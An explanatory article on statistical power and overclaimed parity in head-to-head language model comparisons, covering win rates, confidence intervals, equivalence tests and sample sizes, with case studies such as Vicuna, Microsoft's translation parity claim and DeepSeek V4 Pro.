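# Statistical power and overclaiming in head-to-head language model comparisons

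## What a head-to-head comparison can and cannot show

In a head-to-head comparison, two language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) answer the same written requests, or prompts, and a judge decides which answer to each prompt is better. Developers use these comparisons to check whether a new version improves on the old one, companies use them to choose a supplier, and public leaderboards use them to rank models. The usual result is a win rate, the share of non-tied judgments that favor one model. A win rate of 50% means no overall preference.

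Reports often describe two models as "on par" or "comparable" when the win rate is near 50%. The models may be equally good, but a small test will often fail to separate two models even when one is clearly better. Readers need some basic statistics to judge which explanation is more likely, but only 16% of more than 400 published benchmark papers report any, according to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026).

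### How a blind comparison runs

The tester collects prompts, ideally a representative sample of the requests people will bring to the models, and gives each one to both models in identical wording. The tester then removes the models' names from the two answers, so that reputation doesn't influence the judge, and shuffles their order, so that neither model gains from its position. The judge reads the pair and picks the better answer or declares a tie. After the last prompt, the tester restores the names and counts the wins.

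Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, argue that a large crowd of judges will not score answers consistently on one scale, but that anyone can say which of two answers they prefer. Later evidence supports them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 blind votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, voters became stricter, and the share who rejected both answers as bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair of models. Their preferences between the two models held steady in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, with no trend in the stronger model's share of the decisive votes.

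A pairwise vote records which answer a judge preferred, but not by how much. A judge who finds one answer slightly tidier casts the same vote as a judge who finds the other answer dangerously wrong. A 58% win rate therefore shows only that judges preferred one model's answer on 58 of every 100 decisive prompts. Even a true win rate of exactly 50% does not mean that the models are interchangeable, since one might win most of the mathematics prompts and the other most of the letter-writing prompts.

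### People, models and answer keys

The best-known comparison judged by people is Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023 and is now called Arena. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models side by side, and votes that the left answer is better, the right one is better, they are tied, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and Arena's *FAQ* states that votes cast with the names showing do not count towards the ranking. On 18 November 2026 the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) covered 422 models and 9,191,536 votes. Arena ranks the models by Bradley-Terry rating, a score fitted to all the pairwise results so that the gap between two models' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

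Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so many testers use another language model as the judge. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) published the first systematic study of this practice, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, coding and roleplay, and had GPT-4 compare answers to them. GPT-4 agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another. To guard against position bias, they showed the judge each pair in both orders and counted a win only if the same answer won both times.

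When questions have a known solution, such as a sum or a multiple-choice item, a program can check each answer against a key. This removes taste from the result, but it also excludes most of the tasks people bring to a chatbot, which have no key. Answer-key tests also tend to provide less evidence than their size suggests. Suppose two models answer 1,000 questions and are both right or both wrong on 920 of them. Model A alone is right on 43 and model B alone on 37, so their accuracies differ by 0.6 points. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson et al., 2020) describes the standard test for this situation, McNemar's test, which checks whether the 80 questions on which the models differ split unevenly. The share of such questions, here 8%, is the disagreement rate. The benchmark therefore provides about as much evidence of which model is better as 80 votes would.

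### Forty-three wins to thirty-seven

As a running example, suppose the same numbers come from a test judged by preference. On 80 prompts, with no ties, model A wins 43 and model B wins 37. The figures are invented, but 80 prompts is a realistic number because MT-Bench has 80 questions. A's win rate is 43/80, or 53.8%.

If the tester had picked 80 other prompts, the count would have been different. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends treating the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The tester wants to know the true win rate across that population, and the gap between it and the observed 53.8% is the sampling error. Part of this error comes from the choice of prompts, and part comes from the models, which usually generate text with some randomness and may answer the same prompt well one time and badly the next.

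We can't observe the sampling error in a particular test, but we can estimate its typical size. For a win rate *p* on *n* independent prompts, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is √(0.538 × 0.462/80), or about 5.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 43% to 65%. The 80 judgments are therefore compatible with B leading by roughly four wins to three, at the lower end, and with A leading by nearly two to one, at the upper end.

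This textbook formula gives intervals that are somewhat too narrow on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests with known true scores and found that its nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time at 100 questions. The formula fails worst at the extremes, where a model that gets every question right receives an interval of zero width. They recommend, among other methods, the Wilson interval, which common software includes. For 43 wins out of 80, the Wilson interval runs from 42.9% to 64.3%, close to the textbook interval, so the choice hardly matters in the middle of the scale.

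The "95%" means that if a tester repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true win rate. It does not follow that the one interval at hand has a 95% probability of containing it. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found misreadings like this widespread even among people with advanced statistical training.

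A significance test on the same data assumes that the models are equally good and computes the p-value, which is how often chance alone would produce a split at least as lopsided as the observed one. Two evenly matched models would divide 80 prompts 43 to 37, or more unevenly, in about 58% of tests, so the p-value is 0.58. By convention, researchers call a difference significant when the p-value is below 0.05, which happens when the matching 95% interval excludes 50%. With 80 prompts and an exact test, A would have needed at least 50 wins to reach significance.

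### Why "no significant difference" is not "no difference"

It is correct to report the example as "we found no significant difference between A and B". The data don't support shortening this to "A and B perform equally well", because a test this small would probably have found no significant difference even if one model were better.

Statistical power is the chance that a test with a given sample size detects a real difference of a given size. Card and colleagues give the example of two dialogue systems, one of which 65% of people prefer. An experiment with 100 people has more than an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. With 25 people, the chance drops to about 30%, even though the true preference is the same.

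Suppose that A's true win rate in the running example is 58%, a preference margin (the distance from 50%) of 8 points. A significant result requires 50 wins out of 80, which A would reach only about 24% of the time. About three in four testers who ran the experiment correctly would therefore find no significant difference, and they would be wrong to announce parity. Even at a true win rate of 65%, more than a quarter would miss the difference. As Krishnamachari (2026) writes in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, a non-significant result is "consistent with both equivalence and insufficient power".

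The same win rate can be significant or not, depending on the size of the test. If A had won 430 of 800 prompts, its win rate would still be 53.8%, but the interval would run from 50.3% to 57.2% and A's lead would be significant. In Miller's illustration with two fictional models, a gap of 2.5 points on 5,000 mathematics questions is significant, while a larger gap of 3.1 points on 164 programming problems is not. A reader who took "not significant" to mean "the same" would therefore dismiss the larger gap.

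To support a claim of parity, the tester must set an equivalence margin beforehand, which is the largest difference that would still be too small to matter. With a margin of 5 points, the whole interval for the true win rate must lie between 45% and 55%. The interval in the example, from 43% to 65%, includes 50% and extends beyond both limits, so it supports neither a lead for A nor parity.

Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. In an 80-prompt test, the smallest significant win rate is 50/80, or 62.5%, so if A's true win rate is 58%, every significant finding in A's favour overstates it by at least 4.5 points. Card and colleagues warn that if researchers publish mainly significant results, the literature will fill with such exaggerations.

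Large public rankings have the same problems as small private tests. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed a public ranking of nine models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice examination, and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours were not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. At the top of Arena's text leaderboard in late November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was rated 1,527 ± 10 from 4,262 votes and its Gemini 4 Argon 1,520 ± 5 from 27,193, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly summary of the board. Even with thousands of votes, it was unclear which model was ahead, though that many votes did limit the possible gap to a few points on the scale, which 80 prompts could not have done.

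### Four sources of error

The arithmetic above covers only the error from using too few prompts, which is also the only error that more data will reduce. The reduction is slow because the interval narrows with the square root of the number of prompts. In the running example, going from 80 prompts to 8,000 narrows it from about ±11 points to about ±1. Collecting more prompts and judging them in the same way does not remove three other errors, and only narrows the interval around the wrong value.

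A larger sample does not correct for unrepresentative prompts. If A wins 65% of technical prompts and 45% of all others, a test that is half technical will converge on a 55% win rate for A. But for a company whose staff send one technical request in ten, A's true win rate is 47%, and B is the better choice. Testing eighty thousand prompts with the same half-and-half mix would only make the tester more confident in the wrong model. Benchmark designers often choose the mix themselves. MT-Bench, for example, gives its eight categories equal weight, which may not match any user's prompts.

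Judges also make mistakes. Some are inconsistent, giving a different verdict when shown the same pair again, which pushes results towards parity. If A has the better answer on 65% of prompts and the judge picks the wrong answer one time in five, A's measured win rate settles at 59%, however long the test. Other errors favour one side. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers and then swapped the order, it gave consistent verdicts only 65% of the time, and most of the inconsistency favoured whichever answer came first. Those judges are long out of date, but the problem is not limited to them or to obviously poor judges. Arawjo shows a case where a model judge in "substantial agreement" with human raters would have led a researcher to publish a highly significant difference that did not exist.

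Finally, style can sway a judge independently of content. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing numbered lists and added a reworded copy of the list to each, making the answers longer but no more informative. Two of their three model judges preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 9%. Whether such a preference is an error depends on what the tester wants to know. A company testing which answers its customers enjoy may count a pleasant layout as part of the product, but one testing which model is more often right has to control for layout.

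## How often claims of parity have failed on retest

The known cases show how parity claims can fail, but they are too biased a sample to give a reliable failure rate. Researchers retest a claim when it surprises them, and a retest that confirms the original result attracts little attention, so a reversal such as the fall of Meta's Llama 4 in the arena rankings becomes better known than any claim that held up. To calculate a rate, someone would have to list the parity claims made in some period before knowing how any of them turned out, retest every one, and count the failures.

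Exact repeats of published evaluations would not give the failure rate either. The ReproHum and ReproNLP projects rerun human evaluations from language-processing papers to see whether other researchers get the same scores with the same procedure. A parity claim can pass that check and still be wrong, because the repeat keeps any fault in the original design.

### Vicuna and "90%" of ChatGPT

In March 2023 a team from five universities released Vicuna-13B, a chatbot that cost about $300 to train. The team fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA model on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) claimed "90%* ChatGPT Quality" in the title of the announcement and described the chatbot's answers as "on par with ChatGPT". The asterisk referred to a note that the evaluation was "fun and non-scientific".

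The team had GPT-4 write the test's 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories. GPT-4 then read Vicuna's and ChatGPT's answers side by side and scored each out of ten. ChatGPT received 693 points in total and Vicuna 638, or 92% as many.

A ratio of this kind makes two models look closer than they are. Alpaca, an earlier open chatbot, scored 83% as many points as Vicuna in the same test, yet GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's answer on more than 90% of the questions. The scores also depended on which model's answers were being compared. GPT-4 gave Vicuna's answers 638 points beside ChatGPT's and 704 beside Alpaca's, a difference of 66 points, which is larger than the 55-point gap between Vicuna and ChatGPT.

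GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer better than or equal to ChatGPT's on 45% of the 80 questions, so ChatGPT won the other 44. If there were no ties, ChatGPT needed 50 wins for a statistically significant lead. The test was therefore too small to show that Vicuna was worse, but it also fell far short of showing that Vicuna was as good.

Vicuna's makers published better evidence within three months. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) compared 28 models on three measures. The models included GPT-3.5-turbo, which then powered the free version of ChatGPT, and a Vicuna-13B that may have been retrained since March. In the arena's blind votes, GPT-3.5-turbo had a rating of 1,130 and Vicuna 1,061, a gap that predicts GPT-3.5-turbo would win about 60% of the votes that weren't ties. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 graded each answer separately, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 7.94 out of ten and Vicuna 6.39.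 On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, they scored 70.0% and 52.1%.

The 60% from human voters is close to the 55% or more that the first test found, so that test's data held up better than its headline claim. The gap looks much wider on MMLU, where answers are scored against a key and a wrong answer gets no credit for being well presented.

For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained their own models in much the same way as Vicuna, from LLaMA and other base models and largely on shared ChatGPT conversations. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers to 255 prompts blind with ChatGPT's, and rated roughly 70% of them as equal or better. On tests of general knowledge, factual recall and programming, the same models did no better than their base models and sometimes did worse.

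More prompts would not have exposed this, because the imitation models had learned to write confident, well-organized answers, and crowd workers without expertise or much time missed the errors in them. In one example, ChatGPT and the imitation both give an overview, a list of differences between two learning algorithms and a summary, but ChatGPT's answer is mostly right while the imitation's is wrong throughout. The researchers had also removed coding prompts from the human comparison because crowd workers can't review code reliably, which excluded one of the areas where the imitation models were weakest.

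A narrower claim could have been true. Gudibande and colleagues trained a model only on ChatGPT's answers to factual questions, using about 6,000 generated examples, and its accuracy on such questions quickly approached ChatGPT's.

### Machine translation and human translators

The best-documented dispute over parity is about machine and human translation, but the same statistical reasoning applies to comparisons between models. In March 2018 a Microsoft team announced that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. The team's paper, *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018), defined human parity as no statistically significant difference between the quality scores of the human and machine translations. Testing fewer translations makes parity easier to achieve under that definition.

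The team tested the claim carefully. Bilingual crowd workers saw one sentence at a time and rated from 0 to 100 how accurately a translation conveyed its meaning. Microsoft's best system averaged 69.0 and the professional translation 68.5, each from at least 1,827 ratings. The team ran the evaluation three times on one set of sentences and once on each of three fresh sets. The professionals did not score significantly higher in any round, so an exact repeat would have confirmed the claim.

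In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) retested a parity claim with a different design. They had professional translators choose between the human and the machine version. When the translators judged the accuracy of isolated sentences, they preferred the human version in 86 of 189 decisive judgments, which is not a significant difference. For whole articles they preferred it in 104 of 178 (58%), which is significant. Other judges, who saw only the English and judged how well it read, preferred the human version for both single sentences (62%) and whole articles (69%).

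Some errors are visible only when a judge reads the whole article. In a six-sentence story about a phone app, the machine gave the app three different names, one of which replaced WeChat with Twitter, but a judge who saw only one of those sentences would have little reason to object.

The choice of texts also affected the result. About half of the test set was English news that had been translated into Chinese, so the machine was translating it back. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing and therefore easier for a machine to translate. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) found that the evidence for parity disappeared when the test included only articles originally written in Chinese. It also found that professional translators agreed with one another more than non-experts did and were better at distinguishing human from machine translations.

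The two groups of critics later combined their results in Läubli, Castilho and colleagues' *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020). Two professional translators ranked the human version significantly higher than the machine's, while three language-technology researchers did not. A bilingual team member, who did not know the source of each translation, found at least one error in 118 of 150 machine-translated sentences and 81 of 150 human ones. The group also bought a second professional translation, edited heavily for fluent English. Judges comparing whole articles found no significant difference in accuracy between this version and the machine's, so the finding on parity depended partly on which human translation was used for comparison.

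Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2019), in *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, went back to Microsoft's published data and found a problem of sample size that the other critics had missed. The ratings behind the headline result covered only 181 distinct sentences, each rated nine times per system. Repeated ratings reduce the noise from the raters, but they don't show how a system handles other sentences. Graham and colleagues then split the 181 by original language:

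| Original language | Distinct sentences | Professional translation | Microsoft's best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 92 | 67.1 | 64.3 |
| English | 89 | 70.0 | 73.8 |
| Both | 181 | 68.5 | 69.0 |

The tie came from averaging two results in which humans led on text originally written in Chinese and the machine led on text being translated back into its original language. Graham and colleagues caution that 92 sentences are too few to establish even the human lead, and that low statistical power can produce false claims of parity.

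They also criticized the retests for relying on a handful of judges, who often disagreed, and for not considering power. Like Microsoft, Läubli and colleagues had counted ratings instead of distinct texts. That makes the 58% preference on whole articles less secure than its p-value suggests, though the preference for the human version's English is large enough to hold after some allowance for this. The 2019 Conference on Machine Translation gave the retests further support. It switched to texts originally written in the source language and showed judges the surrounding document. Human translators then finished significantly ahead of an English-to-Czech system that had beaten them under the previous year's rules.

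Together, the retests are good evidence that Microsoft's 2018 parity claim was wrong, more because of the evaluation's design than its sample size. The system translated one sentence at a time, which is why evaluating whole articles exposed its errors. These results don't show how well current models translate.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro on two sets of benchmarks

Sample size had even less to do with the dispute over DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in spring 2026 for anyone to download. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares it with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, both then about two months old. Many of the scores are close. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 both scored 87.5% and Opus 4.6 scored 89.1%. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real software bugs, V4 Pro scored 80.6% and Opus 4.6 scored 80.8%. V4 Pro led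 on eight of the 21 benchmarks that had scores for both it and Opus 4.6.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), read these figures as showing that V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. DeepSeek itself claimed less. It wrote that V4 Pro matched GPT-5.4 in programming contests but trailed the frontier in reasoning by about three to six months and was slightly worse than closed models at agent tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps.

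CAISI ran its own test on nine benchmarks in five domains, including two benchmarks that are not public. It had committed to the suite in advance, so it could not pick benchmarks by their results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's score on one benchmark to check that it had set the model up correctly. CAISI combined the results on a single scale, on which a 200-point increase triples the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored 800 ± 28 and Opus 4.6 scored 999 ± 27, so their 95% intervals are far from overlapping. By this measure, V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old at the time.

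The individual scores show where the gap arose. The weights in this table follow from CAISI's rule that all domains count equally, as do all benchmarks within a domain.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking exercises | 20% | 32% | 46% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 20% | 46% | 63% |
| PortBench | Moving programs to another language | 10% | 44% | 60% |
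| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 10% | 74% | 79% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 10% | 90% | 91% |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad and research-level science | 10% | 74% | 72% |
| Three mathematics contests | Competition problems | 20% | 96–97% | 92–95% |

V4 Pro matched or beat Opus 4.6 on mathematics and was within two points of it on science. It fell 14 to 17 points behind on hacking, abstract puzzles and moving programs between languages, and DeepSeek's report covered none of those three benchmarks. The apparent parity therefore came mainly from the choice of benchmarks, not from a small sample.

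The way each side ran the models also contributed to the discrepancy. On SWE-bench Verified, which both used, the gap was 0.2 points in DeepSeek's table and five points in CAISI's. CAISI notes that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably because its instructions, software tools and limits on generated text differ from theirs.

Brand and Lambert (2026) published the most detailed criticism of CAISI's method in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*. They point out that the three benchmarks with large gaps drive the overall result, and that each is open to objection. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only part of the hacking benchmark and estimated the rest statistically, outsiders can't inspect PortBench, and CAISI scored the abstract puzzles differently from the public leaderboard. They are right about the benchmarks' influence, since the three carry half of the total weight.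 The interval of ±28 does not reflect the choice of weights, so a tester who weighted the domains differently could report an equally narrow interval around another number.

They also object that CAISI ran coding tasks in a bare loop with a command line and a fixed budget, rather than in the coding programs that developers train their models to use. They instead cite an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines a different set of benchmarks by a similar method and puts the usual lag of open models at three to seven months. But Brand thinks open models are closer to the closed ones than Lambert does.

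These objections cast more doubt on the size of the gap than on its existence. Parity with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 would imply a lag of about two months. CAISI estimates eight months, while Epoch's range for open models in general and DeepSeek's own estimate for reasoning both start at three.

CAISI had seen a similar pattern in late 2025 with Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model nearly matched GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test (89.3% against 89.8%), but scored far lower on Cybench, another set of hacking exercises (40.0% against 73.5%).

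Developers still describe very small gaps as wins. In its September report on a later model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek describes the model as "matching or outperforming" top proprietary models and says it surpasses Anthropic's Opus 5 on the programming benchmark Deep-SWE, by 74.2% to 74.0%. On a test of 500 tasks, a gap of 0.2 points would be one task.

### Near-ties that held

Narrower versions of these claims have held up on retest. DeepSeek reported 90.1% for V4 Pro and 91.3% for Opus 4.6 on GPQA Diamond, and CAISI obtained 90% and 91%. Microsoft's result for the accuracy of isolated sentences also held. Läubli and colleagues retested it with professionals instead of crowd workers, a choice between two versions instead of ratings, and text originally written in Chinese instead of the mixed test set, and they still found no significant difference.

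Neither retest shows that the two sides were equal. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so one percentage point is about two questions. If the models disagreed on a tenth of the questions, the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy would extend about four points either way. Raters preferred the human translation in 86 of 189 judgments, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 38% to 53%, so a clear preference for the machine is still possible.

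### Sixteen claims about compressed models

Developers of compressed models routinely claim equivalence. They store a model's internal numbers at lower precision, so that it runs faster or on cheaper hardware, and then report that it has lost little or nothing. Measuring how often these claims fail requires collecting them systematically and then retesting them. Singh (2026) took the first step in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, fixing the rules in advance, going through three defined groups of sources (research papers, official model descriptions and software vendors' documentation), and taking every claim that met the criteria. This produced 17 claims, of which 16 were eligible.

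None of the 16 sources declared an equivalence margin. Ten claimed parity only in words, such as "negligible" or "matches". The other six gave numbers, but each was a result measured afterwards rather than a limit set beforehand. None released question-by-question outputs for the tasks its claim covered, though three released outputs for other tasks.

Small samples were a lesser problem. Five of the claims came with too little usable information for Singh to assess the size of the test, including two that rested on a chart from which no numbers could be extracted. For the other 11, Singh checked whether each test had enough questions to give an equivalence test 80% power with a margin of two percentage points, assuming that the two models were truly equal. Ten did, and the exception was the paper that introduced GPTQ, a popular compression method. It used 1,838 questions, but Singh's calculation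 required 2,010. This shortfall is uncertain because it depends on the disagreement rate between the two models, which no source reported. Singh estimated that rate from other compressed models.

Most of the assessable sources had enough data for an equivalence test at a reasonable margin but had not set a margin. Singh judged whether the evidence was sufficient, not whether the claims were true. The audit describes none of the claims as false and several as very probably correct.

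The sixteen audited claims came from three groups of sources and do not represent the whole field, and Singh worked without a second human reviewer. The count of undersized tests also depended on the choice of margin. For ten days the published count was four, because Singh had treated each source's largest reported loss as its margin. Singh then withdrew that reading and returned to a two-point margin for every source.

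In the same study, Singh also collected a larger set of 1,707 public comparisons between a compressed model and its original on a single task. Among the 1,398 that involved community-made compressions of older models, 5% passed an equivalence test with a two-point margin and 27% showed a significant difference. Among the 309 from a commercial vendor's newer releases, the figures were 17% and 6%. Roughly 70% of the first group and 78% of the second were inconclusive, establishing neither equivalence nor a difference. These comparisons were not published claims of parity, so the percentages are not failure rates.

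Singh also ran an experiment that resembles a retest. GPTQ and a rival method, AWQ, both use a small sample of text to decide how to compress a model. Singh compressed four models with each method, repeated this with five different samples, and compared the results on two benchmarks. In five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the leading method changed with the sample, so a test using only one sample could have favored either method. In one of those five, the average gap was 0.58 points on 1,000 mathematics questions, although on 17.7% of the questions one compressed model was right and the other wrong.

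Nobody outside the releasing organization can retest any of the 16 claims by rerunning the paired comparison on the original results without the missing question-by-question outputs, however many questions the benchmark has. Singh estimates that these outputs would take up a few megabytes for a benchmark of a few thousand questions.

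## Stating the claim: better, no worse or equal

A head-to-head comparison can support a claim that one model is better than the other, that it is no worse by more than a stated margin, or that the two are equal to within a stated margin. These claims need different tests and different numbers of prompts, so the tester should choose one before collecting any answers. None of the 16 audited compression claims had the equivalence margin that "no worse" and "equal" claims need.

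### What each claim has to rule out

An ordinary significance test is enough to support a claim that one model is better. The 95% interval for the win rate must exclude 50%.

A non-inferiority test assumes that the new model is worse by at least the margin unless the data show otherwise. With a margin of 5 points, the data must rule out a true win rate of 45% or less. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) recommends this test when the new model is cheaper, simpler or easier to interpret than the current one, because such a model only has to avoid being meaningfully worse. The test sets no upper limit on the new model's win rate, so passing it doesn't show that the models are equal.

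Saying that one model is "on par with" or "matches" another is a claim of equivalence. To support it, an equivalence test has to rule out a meaningful difference in both directions. This is harder with a small sample, whereas the Microsoft translation team's definition of parity is easier to meet with one.

### The two one-sided tests procedure

The usual equivalence test is the two one-sided tests procedure (TOST), which Lakens (2017) explains for psychology researchers in *Equivalence Tests*. In the running example, where model A won 43 of 80 prompts (53.8%), applying the test with a margin of 5 points takes three steps.

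1. Assume that A's true win rate is only 45%. A sample would then favor A at least this strongly about 6% of the time.
2. Assume that A's true win rate is 55%. A sample would then give A 53.8% or less about 41% of the time.
3. Declare equivalence only if both figures are below 5%.

Neither figure is below 5%, so the data don't support equivalence. A non-inferiority test of A uses only step 1, which A narrowly fails.

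A 90% confidence interval gives the same result, because each one-sided test allows a 5% error at one end. We can conclude that the models are equivalent if the whole interval lies inside the margin. In the example, the interval runs from about 45% to 63%, so the data support equivalence only if the margin is at least about 13 points, which would treat a 63–37 split as a tie.

Krishnamachari recommends the stricter 95% interval over the 90% interval, a choice that can change the conclusion in a close case. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compares a small model with GPT-4o mini on a five-point rating scale, using a margin of 0.25 points. The 90% interval for the difference, from 0.002 to 0.229, lies inside the margin, but a 95% interval would reach the 0.25 limit.

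### How many votes each claim needs

With 80 votes, no result could have shown equivalence within 5 points. Even a 40–40 split has a 90% interval of about ±9 points. Narrowing that interval to ±5 points takes about 270 votes, and having a good chance of showing equivalence takes many more.

The number of votes needed is approximately *n* = (*a* + *b*)² × 0.25 / *m*², where *m* is the margin or the difference to detect, *a* depends on the accepted rate of false claims, *b* depends on the power, and 0.25 is the variance of one vote between evenly matched models. The counts below assume 80% power and a different prompt for each vote, and they exclude ties.

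| Claim | True win rate | *a* | *b* | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model is better | 55% | 1.960 | 0.842 | 785 |
| No worse by more than 5 points | 50% | 1.645 | 0.842 | 619 |
| Equal within 5 points | 50% | 1.645 | 1.282 | 857 |
| Equal within 2 points | 50% | 1.645 | 1.282 | 5,353 |

Equivalence needs a larger *b* than non-inferiority because the interval can cross the margin at either end. For two equal models to pass 80% of the time, the chance of failure can be at most 10% at each end, compared with 20% at the single end that a non-inferiority test checks.

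These counts also hold only if the models are exactly equal. *Through the looking glass*, a guide to non-inferiority trials in medicine, points out that the required sample falls considerably if the new treatment is slightly better. If A's true win rate is 52%, showing that A is no worse by more than 5 points takes about 315 votes instead of 619. Showing equivalence takes about 1,700 votes instead of 857, because the true value is now only 3 points from the upper limit.

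### Choosing the margin

The margin depends on what matters to the people using the result, so no formula can supply it. Krishnamachari advises basing it on something concrete, such as a service agreement or a known level of measurement noise, rather than on a round number.

*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points, or about 16 of 542 tasks, to compare compressed coding models. The smallest gain from upgrading from a 3-billion-parameter model to a 7-billion one was 5.2 points, so a difference inside the margin is smaller than the benefit of that upgrade. The verdicts stay the same for any margin from 2.6 to 3.1 points, a narrow range.

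Other margins are based on the spread of the scores. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because that is about a fifth of a standard deviation, and also reports results for margins of 5 and 7. The spread is a weaker justification because it measures how much scores vary, not how large a difference readers would care about.

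A margin can also be too wide for the question. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) tests whether two conditions are equivalent within 5 points, but elsewhere treats a 5-point effect as meaningful. It acknowledges that the result doesn't rule out such an effect. The test also used only three run averages per condition, because the researchers hadn't linked the answers to the 5,000 individual questions across conditions.

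Campbell and Gustafson (2018), in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, explain that a margin that is too small reduces power, while one that is too large makes the claim meaningless. A tester who has already seen the interval can avoid the first problem by choosing a margin just wide enough to contain it, such as 13 points in the running example, and then claim parity. Fixing the margin beforehand prevents this. If the margin is chosen after the results are seen, the report should label it as such. *PRISM* (2026) uses a 7-point margin that a reviewer suggested after the researchers had seen the main results, and it calls that analysis exploratory.

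Medical researchers usually state their margins but often don't justify them. *Non-inferiority trials* (2016), a review of 168 articles in major journals, found that 98% specified a margin and 45% justified it. In *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* (2024), the median margin for a difference between two percentages was 8 percentage points, and these margins were typically a fifth of the rate in the control group.

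### Scored benchmarks and the disagreement rate

On a benchmark with an answer key, the margin usually applies to accuracy, so the questions on which the models agree are useful evidence. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, A led by 43 to 37 on the 80 questions where the models differed. The 920 questions on which they agreed limit how far apart the two accuracies can be, though they don't help show which model is better. The difference in accuracy is 0.6 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +2.1, so the data support equivalence within about 2 points. The same 43–37 split in preference votes supports equivalence only within 13 points of win rate.

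Singh uses this to calculate how many questions an equivalence test needs. Each question scores +1 if only the first model is right, −1 if only the second is right, and 0 otherwise. If the models are equally accurate, the variance of these scores is the disagreement rate *d*, so the test needs *n* = (1.6449 + 0.8416)² × *d* / *m*² questions.

The GPTQ and AWQ compression methods differed in accuracy by 0.58 points on 1,000 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The GPTQ version alone was right on 9.12% of the questions and the AWQ version alone on 8.54%, so the two differed on 17.66%. These differences largely cancel out in the accuracy gap, which makes it a poor guide to how often the versions differ. By Singh's formula, a 2-point margin would require 2,730 questions.

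That formula is correct for non-inferiority but underestimates the number of questions needed to show equivalence. The constant 0.8416 allows a 20% chance of failure at one end of the interval, but an equivalence test can fail at either end. Two equally accurate models would therefore pass only about 60% of the time, not the 80% that Singh states. Reaching 80% takes a constant of 1.2816, which raises every count by about 39%, so the GSM8K example needs about 3,780 questions. With this correction, showing equivalence within a margin takes more questions than detecting a difference of the same size, the opposite of what Singh states. Only the audited claim that already fell short still does, because the other ten tests had enough questions to meet the higher counts.

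*Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives a formula for equivalence trials that takes the same mistaken shortcut as Singh.

Singh also tabulates the requirement for common benchmarks, using the median disagreement rate between compressed models and their originals. The corrected counts here are rounded to the nearest ten.

| Benchmark | Disagreement rate | Singh's count, 2-point margin | Corrected, 2-point margin | Corrected, 1-point margin |
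|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 14.0% | 2,164 | 3,000 | 11,990 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 7.7% | 1,184 | 1,640 | 6,560 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 4.8% | 749 | 1,040 | 4,150 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 3.4% | 519 | 720 | 2,880 |

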